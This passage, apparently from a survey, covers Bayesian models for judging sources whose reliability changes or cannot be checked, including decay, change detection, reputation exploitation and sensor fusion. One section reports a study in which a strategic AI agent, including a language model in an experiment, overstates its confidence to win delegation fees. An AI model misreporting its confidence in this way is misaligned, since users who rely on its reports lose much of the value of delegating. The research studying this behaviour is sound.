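The window's estimate is noisier than decay's, although both hold ten outcomes' worth of evidence, because decay spreads that weight over more than ten outcomes. A window must also store every outcome in it, while decay needs only two numbers. *TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005), a reputation system for peer-to-peer networks, reduces the storage by averaging older scores over intervals that double in length. Three stored numbers then cover seven periods, with the most detail for the most recent.

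### When forgetting helps

ElSalamouny and colleagues represent the changing source as a hidden Markov model to find out when the benefits of decay outweigh its drawbacks. The source moves at random between states, each with its own success rate, and the observer sees only successes and failures.

They measure the error as the expected squared difference between the estimated reliability and the true probability that the next report is correct, given the source's current state. Their formula gives this error for a very long record. The error depends on r and on the success rate in each state, the probabilities of moving between states, and the long-run share of time spent in each state. These determine how likely it is that the outcomes still in memory came from a different state than the present one. The derivation assumes that the source can always get from any state to any other and does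 not move through them in a fixed cycle.

Stability is the probability that the source stays in its present state at the next step. In their main example, the source has four states with success rates of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and when it leaves one it is equally likely to enter any of the other three. ElSalamouny and colleagues plot the error for this source. The formula gives the following values:

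| Stability | Error with all history kept | Error with r = 0.9 | Best r | Error with the best r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.011 | No decay | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.052 | 0.042 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.109 | 0.060 | 0.62 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.021 | 0.87 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.008 | No decay | 0 |

At a stability of 0.4, the source switches so often that its recent outcomes predict the next one poorly. The long-run average of 0.5 is a better guess, and keeping all the evidence is the way to find it. At a stability of 1, the source never changes, so discarding evidence only adds noise. Decay helps between these extremes, when states last for a while but do change. At a stability of 0.99, for example, it reduces the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) from 38 percentage points to 14.

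The best r varies widely, however, and depends on facts about the source that the operator may not know. Buchegger and Le Boudec suggest

r = 1 − 1/m

where m is roughly the number of observations over which it makes sense to treat the source as constant. They derive it by matching memories: for a constant source, the decayed model after a very long record holds as much evidence as the standard one after m observations. ElSalamouny and colleagues object that the rule comes with no method for estimating m.

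An operator can choose a poor r even when m is correct. In the four-state example, a source with a stability of 0.99 stays in each state for 100 checks on average. An operator who set m to 100 would choose r = 0.99 and get an error of 0.080, almost four times the error with r = 0.87. The error is larger because a memory as long as the average stay usually contains much evidence from the previous state. If she applied the rule to increasingly stable sources, the error would settle near 0.083 instead of shrinking to zero. ElSalamouny and colleagues note the underlying problem that the error has no single limit as stability and r both approach 1. The rule is safer if m is well below the average stay, at least when the states differ as much as they do here.

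The choice of decay factor matters less in some applications. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations between language models, recalculated the agents' trust scores from logged evidence using four decay factors. The scores identified 86.5 per cent of adversaries with r = 0.5, 89.8 per cent with 0.7, 91.0 per cent with 0.9 and 89.8 per cent with no decay. With r at 0.7 or higher, the results differ by at most 1.2 percentage points. Because the evidence was fixed, the comparison leaves out any effect different scores would have had on the negotiations.

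### Modelling the change itself

Decay treats a failure the same way whether it is isolated or part of a run. An operator who knows how a source tends to change can do better by tracking which state the source is in, a method called hidden Markov filtering.

In another example from ElSalamouny and colleagues, the source has a normal state, in which it is right 95 per cent of the time, and a faulty state, in which it is right 5 per cent of the time. At each step it has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the normal state and a 25 per cent chance of leaving the faulty one. After a long run of successes, the operator gives the normal state a probability of 0.99 and the next report a 0.94 chance of being correct. If that report is wrong, Bayes' theorem lowers the probability that the source was in the normal state to 0.83. After allowing for a possible switch since then, the operator gives a probability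 of 0.87 that the source is now in the normal state and a 0.83 chance that its next report is correct.

A second failure lowers that chance to 0.44 and a third to 0.30. With exponential decay and r = 0.9, the estimates after one, two and three failures are 0.83, 0.76 and 0.69. If a success follows the first failure instead, the filter returns at once to 0.94, while the decayed estimate recovers only to 0.84. The filter can therefore discount an isolated failure and still react quickly to several in a row.

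It needs four numbers that the operator will rarely know in advance. ElSalamouny (2011), in *Probabilistic trust models in network security*, tested how well a model performs when a computer has to estimate them from the record. He simulated the four-state source, generated 10,000 records of 200 outcomes for each setting, and compared decay with a fitted two-state hidden Markov model. The fitted model was more accurate when stability was below one half. At higher stability, it was still more accurate for most values of r, but decay was slightly more accurate for values close to the best one. ElSalamouny notes that finding those values requires knowing how the source behaves. The simulation favours the fitted model in one respect, because the source was itself a hidden Markov model, though with more states.

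In change-point detection, the operator instead tests whether reliability has shifted since some earlier check. To watch for a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 with the cumulative sum test, one standard method, she keeps a running total that starts at zero. A failure is five times as probable at θ = 0.5 as at θ = 0.9, so each failure adds the logarithm of five, 1.61. A success is five-ninths as probable, so each success subtracts 0.59. She resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. When it passes a threshold, she concludes that the detector has changed, discards the old record and starts again from the prior.

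With a threshold of 6.9, false alarms come at least 1,000 checks apart on average. After a real drop, the total rises by about 0.51 per check, so the test takes about 14 checks to detect it. The decayed estimate fell to 0.7 in five checks, but 0.7 is only 2.3 standard deviations below its usual value, and an operator who treated every such dip as a fault would raise false alarms much more often. The test is best suited to sudden changes of roughly the size the operator expects. A slow decline can go on for a long time before the total reaches the threshold.

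In *AECG*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare two Beta records, which requires no guess about the size of the drop. They studied teams of language-model agents that store procedures, called skills, and reuse them on later tasks. Each skill has a slow record, which keeps all its evidence, and a fast one, which decays towards the prior. The propagation step in MATE, the sensor-fusion system, works similarly. If the fast mean falls below the slow one by more than chance would explain, the skill becomes a candidate for review. A skill that has always been poor has low means in both records, so the comparison detects decline rather than low quality.

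When Tian and colleagues deliberately corrupted some skills, the system reviewed them after 3.8 uses on average, compared with 9.7 when it had only the slow record. The number of failed uses of corrupted skills fell from 17.9 to 6.4. A failure counts against a skill only if two language-model judges both attribute it to the skill, while successes need no such agreement. This protects skills from unfair penalties but probably makes the records too favourable. Tian and colleagues say they use the Beta distributions for scoring, not as posteriors from a full Bayesian model. More generally, multiplying old evidence by r is a convenient rule that does not follow from Bayes' theorem alone.

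An operator who does not know how changeable a source is can also estimate this volatility from the record. A simple way is to run the plain and decayed models side by side. After each outcome, she multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to that outcome, and her estimate is the weighted average of theirs. Suppose the detector with 90 successes in 100 now fails three times in a row. The plain model gave these failures probabilities of about 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, and the decayed model gave them 0.17, 0.24 and 0.31. The three failures therefore shift the odds by a factor of eight towards the decayed model.

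While the source is steady, the plain model predicts slightly better and slowly gains weight. After a very long steady period, the decayed model has so little weight that a few failures cannot restore it, so the original difficulty returns. The operator can prevent this by giving every model a minimum weight, but she then has to choose the minimum.

### Adaptation depends on checking

These delays are all counted in checks, but the operator also receives unverified reports between checks. If she verifies a random fraction v of reports, k checks take k/v reports on average. With one report in ten verified, the five checks needed at r = 0.9 take about 50 reports, of which about 25 will be wrong. The plain model's 98 checks take 980 reports. A smaller r would reduce the number of checks but make the estimate noisier.

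Sparse checking also makes the source look less stable. ElSalamouny derives how a source appears to someone who takes part in only some of its interactions, and the result applies equally to an operator who verifies reports at random. If A is the table of probabilities for moving between states from one report to the next, the table from one verified report to the next is

vA(I − (1 − v)A)^−1

where I is the identity matrix. The four-state source with a stability of 0.99 has an apparent stability of 0.91 when she verifies one report in ten, and 0.57 when she verifies one in a hundred. In the second case, the source will be in a different state at the next check 43 per cent of the time, so even her latest outcome is a weak guide to how reliable it will be by then.

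*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for sparse checking. In its system, a language model consults several advisers and learns from verified answers how reliable each one is on different kinds of question, using a Bayesian regression instead of Beta distributions. Verifying about 170 questions, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, clearly improved the system's accuracy, and most of the possible gain came well before full verification. But the test did not include advisers whose reliability changed. The regression weights all past outcomes equally, so it should adapt slowly after a long record, much as the plain Beta model does.

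A model can discount old evidence each time a new outcome arrives or as time passes. Under the first method, a sensor that nobody has checked for a year keeps last year's score. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), which concerns agents that share what their sensors detect, makes the amount of forgetting proportional to elapsed time, up to a maximum.

Buchegger and Le Boudec also reduce the evidence periodically when there are no new observations, so that a network node that everyone has excluded for misbehaviour can redeem itself. However, they multiply α and β by the same factor, which leaves the mean α/(α + β) unchanged, and they use the mean to decide whether a node is misbehaving. Fading alone therefore cannot readmit the node, and only gives more weight to the next observation or the next report from another node. If the evidence faded towards a fixed prior instead,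 the estimate would drift back towards one half, and the node would eventually get another chance if the operator's threshold was below one half.

The formula k/v also assumes that v stays the same whatever the estimate. People may check a source less as they come to trust it, which is sensible if checking takes a lot of effort. The delay is then longest for the most trusted sources, whose errors people are also most likely to act on.

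### Sources that change because people trust them

A fault in a detector doesn't depend on how much anyone trusts it, but a dishonest source may build a good record to exploit later, as the sellers of the fake painting on eBay did.

Suppose the operator acts on reports from any source with an estimated reliability of at least 0.8. Under the plain model, if a source has made 100 correct reports, 25 false ones in a row bring its estimate below 0.8. This number grows with the length of the record, by about one false report for every four correct ones. With r = 0.9, two false reports bring the estimate below 0.8, however long the record was. But if the operator goes on checking, three correct reports raise it above 0.8 again.

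Srivatsa and colleagues designed TrustGuard for sources that alternate between building a reputation and exploiting it. They warn that if the history is short, past misconduct soon stops counting against such a source. Their score combines recent performance, the historical average and the difference between the two, and it gives more weight to a fall than to a rise. For example, suppose recent performance and history each have a weight of 0.5, a rise has 0.1 and a fall has 1. A source that drops from 0.9 to 0.5 then scores 0.30, while one that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.74. Without the difference term, both would score 0.70.

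A score of 0.30 is lower than the source's success rate in either period, so it is a penalty, not an estimate of θ. The penalty may deter a source that wants to keep its reputation, but it would make an operator discard usable readings from a sensor that has merely developed a fault.

Narrower records also limit how far an agent can exploit a good reputation. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* keeps a separate Beta distribution for each agent and each object it reports on. A new distribution starts from the agent's general reliability, but without the evidence behind it. A hundred correct reports about other cars therefore cannot outweigh contrary evidence about the car in question.

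A source can also mislead people by misstating its confidence. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse an AI agent that privately knows whether it is likely to succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence to a user. The user can pay a fee to delegate the task, or do it herself at greater cost and be sure of success. She sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones try to maximise their fees.

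Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by the strategic agent is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game, because the agent would gain by deviating. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation for honesty.

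How much an agent exaggerates its confidence depends on its reputation. Arghal and colleagues study a user who delegates only when the agent reports high confidence. They find that an agent whose reputation can survive a failure claims high confidence on every hard task. If the agent would lose the user's trust after one failure, and it values the next fee enough, it exaggerates only some of the time, but more often the more the user trusts it. This breaks the Beta model's assumption that θ does not depend on the estimate, because a rise in the agent's reputation lowers the success rate of its high-confidence reports.

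They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. In cases where the theory predicts it would always do this, it did so only 72 per cent of the time, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate. They also tried real mathematics questions, on which the model had to judge its own chances. When it stated a confidence of at least 0.9, its answers were right 86.8 per cent of the time if it had simply been asked for its confidence, but 74.0 per cent of the time within the game.

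An operator who kept a Beta record of high-confidence reports alone would eventually learn the lower figure and stop over-trusting them, but she could not recover the information missing from the agent's reports about which tasks were hard. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes the model's exaggerated reports at face value loses 68 per cent of the gains from delegating, and that 71 per cent of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model exaggerates. These figures come from a two-round game with a simulated user, so they may not apply to long working relationships. The reason some loss remains is more general, since no method of updating can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones if the agent describes both in the same way.

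### When the model adapts

The decayed Beta model can follow a source if each state lasts much longer than the model's memory, and if the memory is long enough to tell the states apart. These two requirements are hard to satisfy together when the changes are small. With r = 0.9, a fall in reliability from 0.9 to 0.5 is easy to see, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.85 is smaller than the estimate's ordinary fluctuations. To reduce the estimate's standard deviation to 0.025, the operator needs r to be about 0.986, and the estimate then takes 50 checks to move halfway to a new value, or 500 reports if she verifies one in ten. A source that drifts by five percentage points every few hundred reports will change again before she has measured the last change.

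She also needs some idea of how long the source's states last, either from knowledge of similar sources or from a method that learns it. She has to keep checking some reports even when her estimate is very high or very low, and she must not choose which ones to check based on whether they are likely to be right. Finally, the source must not adjust its behaviour to her estimate. If it does, a smaller r reduces the number of false reports it can make before she stops trusting it, but also the number of correct reports it needs to regain her trust.

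## Theory and simulation: judging a source when the truth is not revealed

An operator who checks one report in ten can count a source's successes and failures, but a juror usually cannot. She has to decide during the trial how far to believe a witness, and often nobody will ever find out whether the testimony was right. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, contrasts such cases with a pregnancy test, whose result anyone can eventually compare with the facts. Without that comparison, the listener's only evidence about the source is the content of its reports, which she can judge only against what she already believed. In Merdes's example, a listener who hears a witness say that the earth is flat should become slightly more inclined to believe the claim and much less inclined to believe the witness.

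### Updating the claim and the source together

Suppose the operator gives a claim the probability p, and a source with a Beta(α, β) distribution and mean m reports that the claim is true. As before, the source is right with probability θ whether the claim is true or false. For any given θ, the probability of this report is then

pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ)

Multiplying the Beta curve by this expression gives a mixture of two Beta curves:

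w × Beta(α + 1, β) + (1 − w) × Beta(α, β + 1)

where w = pm/(pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)). The weight w is also the claim's new probability. If the claim is true, the source has just had a success, and if it is false, a failure. The operator does not know which, so she keeps both curves and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. Her new estimate of reliability is (α + w)/(α + β + 1), which is the verified update with w in place of the 1 or 0 that a check would have supplied.

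The table shows what happens when a source with a Beta(9, 3) distribution, and so an estimated reliability of 0.75, asserts a claim.

| Prior probability of the claim | New probability of the claim | New estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known to be false) | 0 | 0.692 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.712 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.736 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.766 |
| 1 (known to be true) | 1 | 0.769 |

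When p = 0.5, the probability of the report is one half for every θ, so the operator learns nothing about the source, although she learns a good deal about the claim. The report does not change her belief about the claim when m = 0.5, but it still changes her estimate of the source if p differs from 0.5.

The mixture is not a Beta distribution, so two numbers are not enough to store it. Adding w to α and 1 − w to β would give the right mean, but it would raise the evidence count even when the operator had learned nothing about the source. The same problem arises when an outcome is scored half right because nobody could judge it. If the truth may emerge later, it is better to keep both Beta curves, because verification removes one of them.

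### Randomisers and liars

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simpler model in 2003. A source is either perfectly reliable, with probability ρ, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth. After a positive report, the probability that the source is reliable becomes

pρ/(pρ + a(1 − ρ))

With a = 0.5, this amounts to replacing the Beta curve with two spikes, at θ = 1 and θ = 0.5. If p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the probability of the claim rises from 0.3 to 0.56, as it does for the Beta(9, 3) source, because the mean reliability is also 0.75. The probability that the source is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

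Trust in a source falls after it says "yes" if the listener's prior probability for the claim, p, is lower than the probability that an unreliable source would say "yes", a. Henderson and Gebharter derive this condition in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. A report can therefore count against a source even if the listener thought the claim fairly likely. If unreliable witnesses say "yes" 80 per cent of the time, a "yes" to a claim with a prior probability of 0.7 is weak evidence that the witness is unreliable.

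The model cannot represent a source that is good but fallible. As Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) point out in *Formal models of source reliability*, a source that answers yes, no and yes to the same question cannot be perfectly reliable. The model therefore gives it a reliability of zero and returns the claim to its prior probability. The model also cannot represent a source that is wrong more often than chance.

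Laputa, a model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows for both. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) describes it as a network of inquirers who all want to know whether one claim is true. Each inquirer holds a probability for the claim and a full distribution over θ for every source, including her own investigations. The updates for a single report are the ones derived above. A report raises her trust in its source if she thought it more likely true than false and lowers it if she thought it more likely false, whether or not she trusted the source before. If her trust in a source has fallen below one half, she believes a claim less when that source asserts it.

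Laputa simplifies the calculation between reports by storing the new probability of the claim and the new distribution over θ separately, which discards the dependence between them. Suppose a source starts at Beta(2, 1), the claim starts at 0.5, and the source asserts the claim ten times. If the reports are independent given θ, the exact calculation gives odds of 11 to 1 in favour of the claim. Laputa's procedure gives more than 1,000 to 1, because it uses trust in the source to raise the probability of the claim, then uses that higher probability to raise trust in the source. Vallinder and Olsson recognise a related problem, that an inquirer will update every time the same assertion is repeated. They suggest reading each message as a claim to have found a new, independent reason.

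Even with the exact calculation, if a source says "true" in 80 per cent of an endless series of reports, the odds that the claim is true level off at 4 to 1. This is because a source with θ = 0.8 reporting on a true claim produces the same record as one with θ = 0.2 reporting on a false claim, so only the prior can distinguish the two cases.

Merdes and colleagues make a stronger criticism. They argue that the exact calculation does not really learn about the source at all, because it gives the same answer whether the reports arrive together or one at a time. This argument seems too broad, since the verified Beta update does not depend on order either, and nobody doubts that it learns. What the source says about one claim also affects, as it should, how far the operator believes it about the next. But Merdes and colleagues are right that more reports on a single unverified claim will not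 outweigh the prior for reliability, whereas more checks would.

### What the simulations found

Merdes and colleagues tested both models in a simulated world, building on *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018). In each run, a claim was true with a set probability (the base rate), and a source made ten reports on it, each correct with probability θ. They varied the base rate and θ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and ran every combination 1,000 times. The Laputa agent started from Beta(2, 1). The Bovens–Hartmann agent, which they also made to update one report at a time, started with a probability of 0.66 that the source was reliable. A third agent assumed a reliability of 0.66 and never revised it. They scored each agent by the squared difference between its final probability and the truth.

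When the agents started with p = 0.5, all three scored almost the same. Such an agent learns nothing about the source from the first report, but that report sets the belief it uses to judge later ones. A consistent liar therefore looks just like a consistent truth-teller. No agent handled sources below θ = 0.5 well, even though the Laputa agent can represent them.

The agents then received the true base rate as their prior. The Laputa agent now did noticeably better than the fixed-trust agent when sources were usually wrong, though its errors remained large over much of the range. When sources were highly reliable and base rates were extreme, it did worse than the fixed-trust agent and worse than it had done without the base rate.

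An example explains both results. Suppose 95 per cent of claims of some type are true, this one happens to be false, and an honest source denies it ten times. After two denials, the Laputa agent's probability for the claim has fallen only from 0.95 to 0.90, while its estimate of the source's reliability has fallen from 0.67 to 0.43. The agent now considers the source more likely to be wrong than right, so the third denial raises its probability for the false claim to 0.92, and later denials raise it further. The agent with fixed trust ends with a probability of about 0.02, close to the correct value of 0.

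If the claim is instead true and a liar denies it ten times, the evidence is identical, so each agent reaches the same conclusion as before, but now the Laputa agent is right and the other is badly wrong. (The exact calculation gives 0.63 in both cases.) Which agent does better on average depends on whether surprising reports come more often from honest sources or from habitual liars. About half the simulated sources were worse than chance, which favours an agent that can detect liars. An operator who meets few such sources would probably gain less from judging by expectation than these averages suggest. Merdes concludes that the strategy can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically in less favourable conditions.

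Vallinder and Olsson used Laputa to test whether inquirers benefit from overrating themselves. They gave twenty inquirers private evidence, did not let them communicate, and measured the average rise in the probability they gave to the truth. When the evidence was right 60 per cent of the time, raising initial trust in it from 0.6 to 0.7 increased this gain by 70 per cent. A similar amount of overconfidence increased the gain by 19 per cent when the evidence was right 70 per cent of the time, and by 9 per cent when it was right 80 per cent of the time.

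They attribute the benefit to a "spiral of distrust". An inquirer who gets misleading results early on comes to believe the wrong answer and distrust her own evidence, so she later takes good results as evidence for the opposite of what they indicate. Overconfidence protects her from this. The explanation is plausible, but the spiral depends on the misleading results coming first. In an exact calculation, the order of the results would not matter, so overconfidence may help largely because it offsets an error introduced by Laputa's shortcut.

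### Agreement with one's own errors

A listener who judges a source by expectation checks its claims against her own opinions. If she gives claims a probability of 0.9 and 90 per cent of them are true, a source with reliability θ = 0.9 will assert 82 per cent of them and a coin-tosser 50 per cent, so she can estimate θ from the rate of agreement. If only 70 per cent of those claims are true, the same good source will assert 66 per cent of them, and she will put its reliability at about 0.70. An adviser who simply endorses whatever she thinks likely tells her nothing new and is right only 70 per cent of the time, but he will agree with her every time, so her estimate of his reliability will climb towards 1.

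Vallinder and Olsson deny that this is confirmation bias in any objectionable sense, because Laputa treats expected and unexpected reports symmetrically. This is true of a first report. With a Beta(9, 3) source and a claim at 0.9, an assertion multiplies the odds of the claim by 3 and a denial divides them by 3. But the first assertion raises the source's estimated reliability to 0.766, so a second assertion multiplies the odds by 3.28. A first denial lowers the estimate, so a second denial divides the odds by only 2.47. The exact factor for the second report is 2.5 in both directions, so in this example Laputa gives the second denial almost the right weight and the second assertion too much.

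In *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) base a theory of human bias on this shortcut. They expect people to use it because it saves memory. Storing every dependence among 300 yes-or-no beliefs would take about 10^90 numbers, while treating the beliefs as independent takes only 600. In their simulations, a reliable source is right 75 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 50 per cent, and the listener starts out undecided about which type the source is.

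Under these assumptions, two people can hear the same balanced evidence and end up disagreeing more. Suppose one person initially gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. One source then asserts the claim three times, and another denies it three times. With the shortcut, the first person ends at 0.88 and the second at 0.16. If they keep track of the dependence between claim and source, both end where they began. The shortcut also gives early evidence more weight than late evidence and makes a source that agrees with the listener seem more informative than one that disagrees.

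A defender of the Bayesian approach can reply that people with different priors ought to respond differently to the same evidence. Henderson and Gebharter examine this reply using the Bovens–Hartmann model without any shortcut. A single report can move two people's beliefs about the source in opposite directions, but never their beliefs about the claim. Two conflicting reports from independent sources can polarise beliefs about the claim too. In their example, Alice initially gives the claim a probability of 0.75 and trusts the first source at 0.6 and the second at 0.4. Bob starts at 0.25, with the trust values reversed. An unreliable source affirms the claim with probability a = 0.4. After the first source affirms the claim and the second denies it, Alice's probability rises to 0.87 and Bob's falls to 0.20.

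Neither Alice nor Bob has made a mistake, so the reply holds here, but only within narrow limits. If they had trusted the two sources equally, their beliefs about the claim could not have diverged, however far apart they started. If they had swapped their initial opinions of the claim but kept their opinions of the sources, they would have converged. Even when a is 0.5, the value most favourable to polarisation, only a quarter of the possible combinations of trust can produce it.

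Henderson and Gebharter doubt that their model explains the best-known experiment on belief polarisation, in which Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies with opposite conclusions. Both groups reported becoming more convinced of their original view. Defending this as rational requires differences in trust that existed before people read the conclusions. But the studies looked alike, and readers had no reason to trust one more than the other until they saw what it concluded.

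If people use this shortcut, the bias should shrink when they consider all the evidence at once. Pilgrim and colleagues found two relevant earlier experiments. In one, people choosing between two restaurants favoured the one whose best feature came first, but only if they read the features one at a time rather than together on a page. In the other, a simulated election, people who formed opinions as they went along came to like their favourite candidate more after reading something bad about him, while those asked to remember the information liked him less. The restaurant result is cleaner, because the people asked to remember information in the election also expected to have to justify their choice, which may have made them more careful. To reproduce the election result, Pilgrim and colleagues also had to assume that unreliable sources are usually wrong, not just random.

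### Whether people judge sources this way

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their opinion of a speaker based only on what the speaker claims. Participants read short scenarios. In one, Michael, who is either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommends either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Some participants rated the claim from 0 to 10 before and after learning who had made it, while others rated the speaker's reliability before and after hearing the claim. Participants in the first two experiments were recruited mainly through a Swedish university's mailing lists, and those in the next two through an online labour market.

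| What participants rated | First pair (99 and 131 people) | Second pair (79 and 79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, after learning of a reliable speaker | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Claim, after learning of an unreliable speaker | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Speaker, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Speaker, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Expected claims improved the speaker's rating in both pairs, but unexpected claims clearly lowered it only in the first. In the second, the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.64 to 0.22, which is compatible with a modest fall or none.

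Claims were less convincing when they came from unreliable speakers than when no speaker was given. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence for Laputa, since a Bovens–Hartmann randomiser would leave belief unchanged. But participants were asked how convincing the claim was, and some may have rated it lower because an addict is a poor advocate for it, without coming to believe the opposite. An addict who recommends valium also has an obvious motive, so that item tests more than whether the claim was expected.

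In a fifth experiment, the researchers did not mention reliability to the 416 participants. Participants overheard a speaker make an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a second, neutral claim from the same speaker. They rated the neutral claim 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. A control group, who saw only the neutral claim, rated it 0.09 points lower than the expected-claim group and 0.56 points higher than the unexpected-claim group, but neither difference was conclusive by the researchers' criterion. This asymmetry roughly matches the Beta update for a trusted source, in which an unexpected claim lowers trust more than an expected claim raises it.

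If one economist predicts an unlikely crash, a listener should trust her less. If others independently predict the same crash, it becomes more probable, and the listener's trust in the first economist should recover. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, looked for this U-shaped pattern in two experiments with 100 people each. Participants read that the British stock market had historically had a 5 per cent chance of crashing within any six months, and then saw three economists say in turn that they were certain it would crash. For comparison, participants also read three biologists' predictions that Norway's salmon population would grow, which had historically had an 85 per cent chance of happening.

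In the first experiment, participants on average put the probability of a crash at 0.32 and the reliability of economists at 0.60. Starting from these values, the Bovens–Hartmann model with a = 0.5 lowers the first economist's reliability to 0.49 after her own report, then raises it to 0.66 and 0.73 as the others agree. Participants' ratings also fell and then rose. Madsen and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 10,900 for the fall and over 100 billion for the recovery. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there was a change than if there was none. The second experiment repeated the pattern, with factors of about 350 and 73,000. Participants also revised their rating of the first economist although she had said nothing more, and by the end of the crash scenario they rated all three about equally.

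These tests check only the direction of each change, and the model predicts size less well. In the first experiment, participants initially rated the salmon claim at 0.81 and the biologists' reliability at 0.73. From these ratings, the model predicts a rise in reliability to 0.84, but participants' ratings barely changed. Predictable agreement may raise people's trust less than the model predicts, or people may not treat a 0-to-100 reliability scale as the probability the model requires.

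Madsen and colleagues then told participants where the experts had studied. In the first experiment, the experts had all attended the same school, and learning that it was a poor one sharply reduced belief in both the claims and the experts. In the second, participants learned only whether the experts had attended the same school or different ones, not how good the schools were. Participants told of a shared school lowered their ratings in both scenarios, while those told of different schools did not clearly do so. In the crash scenario, however, a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two groups in how much their ratings changed. The evidence that people discount experts who share a background is therefore weaker when people do not know whether that background was good or bad.

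## Sensor fusion: the formulas and the simulation tests

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, which requires deciding how much each reading adds to the others. The standard formulas assume that the quality of each sensor is known and that the sensors' errors are independent. The Beta model can help estimate the quality, but it does not make the errors independent.

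### Weighting by variance

Suppose two rangefinders on a drone measure the distance to a wall. One reads 10 metres and the other 14. Neither reads too high or too low on average, and the variance of their errors (the average squared error) is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. If the engineer gives the second reading a weight of w and the first a weight of 1 − w, and the errors are independent, her estimate has a variance of

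(1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 4

The variance is smallest when w = 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The estimate is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8, with a variance of 0.8, lower than either sensor's. The weights are proportional to the inverses of the two variances, 1 and 1/4, and the same rule works for any number of sensors.

A Kalman filter applies this weighting over time. It holds a current estimate with variance P and corrects it whenever a reading with variance R arrives:

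new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate), where K = P/(P + R)

K is the Kalman gain. With an old estimate of 10, P = 1, R = 4 and a reading of 14, the gain is 0.2 and the new estimate is again 10.8. If the drone hovers and the second sensor takes more readings, the gain falls to 1/6 and then 1/7. A Beta model with an evidence count of 4 takes steps of the same sizes. If the drone may move, the filter adds variance to its old estimate before each reading. Adding 0.2 each time keeps the gain at 0.2, so old readings lose weight at a constant rate, as under exponential decay.

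All of this fails if the sensors share errors. Suppose both rangefinders rely on the same faulty estimate of the drone's own position, and the second has all of the first one's error plus some of its own. Their variances are still 1 and 4, and the formula still gives a combined variance of 0.8. The actual variance is 1.12, which is worse than using the first sensor alone. Adding more sensors with the same fault would lower the calculated variance further without reducing the shared error.

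An engineer can test whether the stated variances are plausible by comparing the square of each gap with its expected value, the sum of the variances. Here the gap is 4 metres, so its square is 16, while the expected value is 1 + 4 = 5. If the variances are right, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time, so one such reading is weak evidence that they are wrong. Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic*, object that classical checks of this kind do not show how uncertain their results are when there are few samples. They restate the check in subjective logic, which represents that uncertainty separately.

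### Weighting yes-or-no detectors

Three detectors check an image for a threat. The first is right 90 per cent of the time and detects one. The other two are each right 60 per cent of the time and detect none. A majority vote would give "no threat".

If each detector is equally accurate whether or not a threat is present, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of a threat by θ/(1 − θ) for each yes and divides them by the same quantity for each no. Starting from even odds, the first detector raises them to 9 to 1. Each of the others divides them by 1.5, which leaves 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8 for yes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so engineers call this log-odds fusion:

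log 9 − log 1.5 − log 1.5 = log 4

The calculation is a weighted vote in which each detector's weight is log(θ/(1 − θ)). The 90 per cent detector has 5.4 times the weight of a 60 per cent one, so outvoting it takes six of the weaker detectors.

Those six would have to make their errors independently. If they were copies of one program processing the same image, they would always agree and should count as one. The correct odds would then be 9/1.5, or 6 to 1 in favour of yes, a probability of 0.86. An engineer who counted all six would get 0.44 and conclude that there was probably no threat. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) partly corrects for dependence when adding up evidence from repeated dealings within the same group of agents. The engineer has to decide what fraction of each record to treat as dependent.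 The method averages that part and adds the rest in full. If two records each contain eight successes and the fraction is one half, the total is 12 instead of 16.

### Where a learned reliability enters

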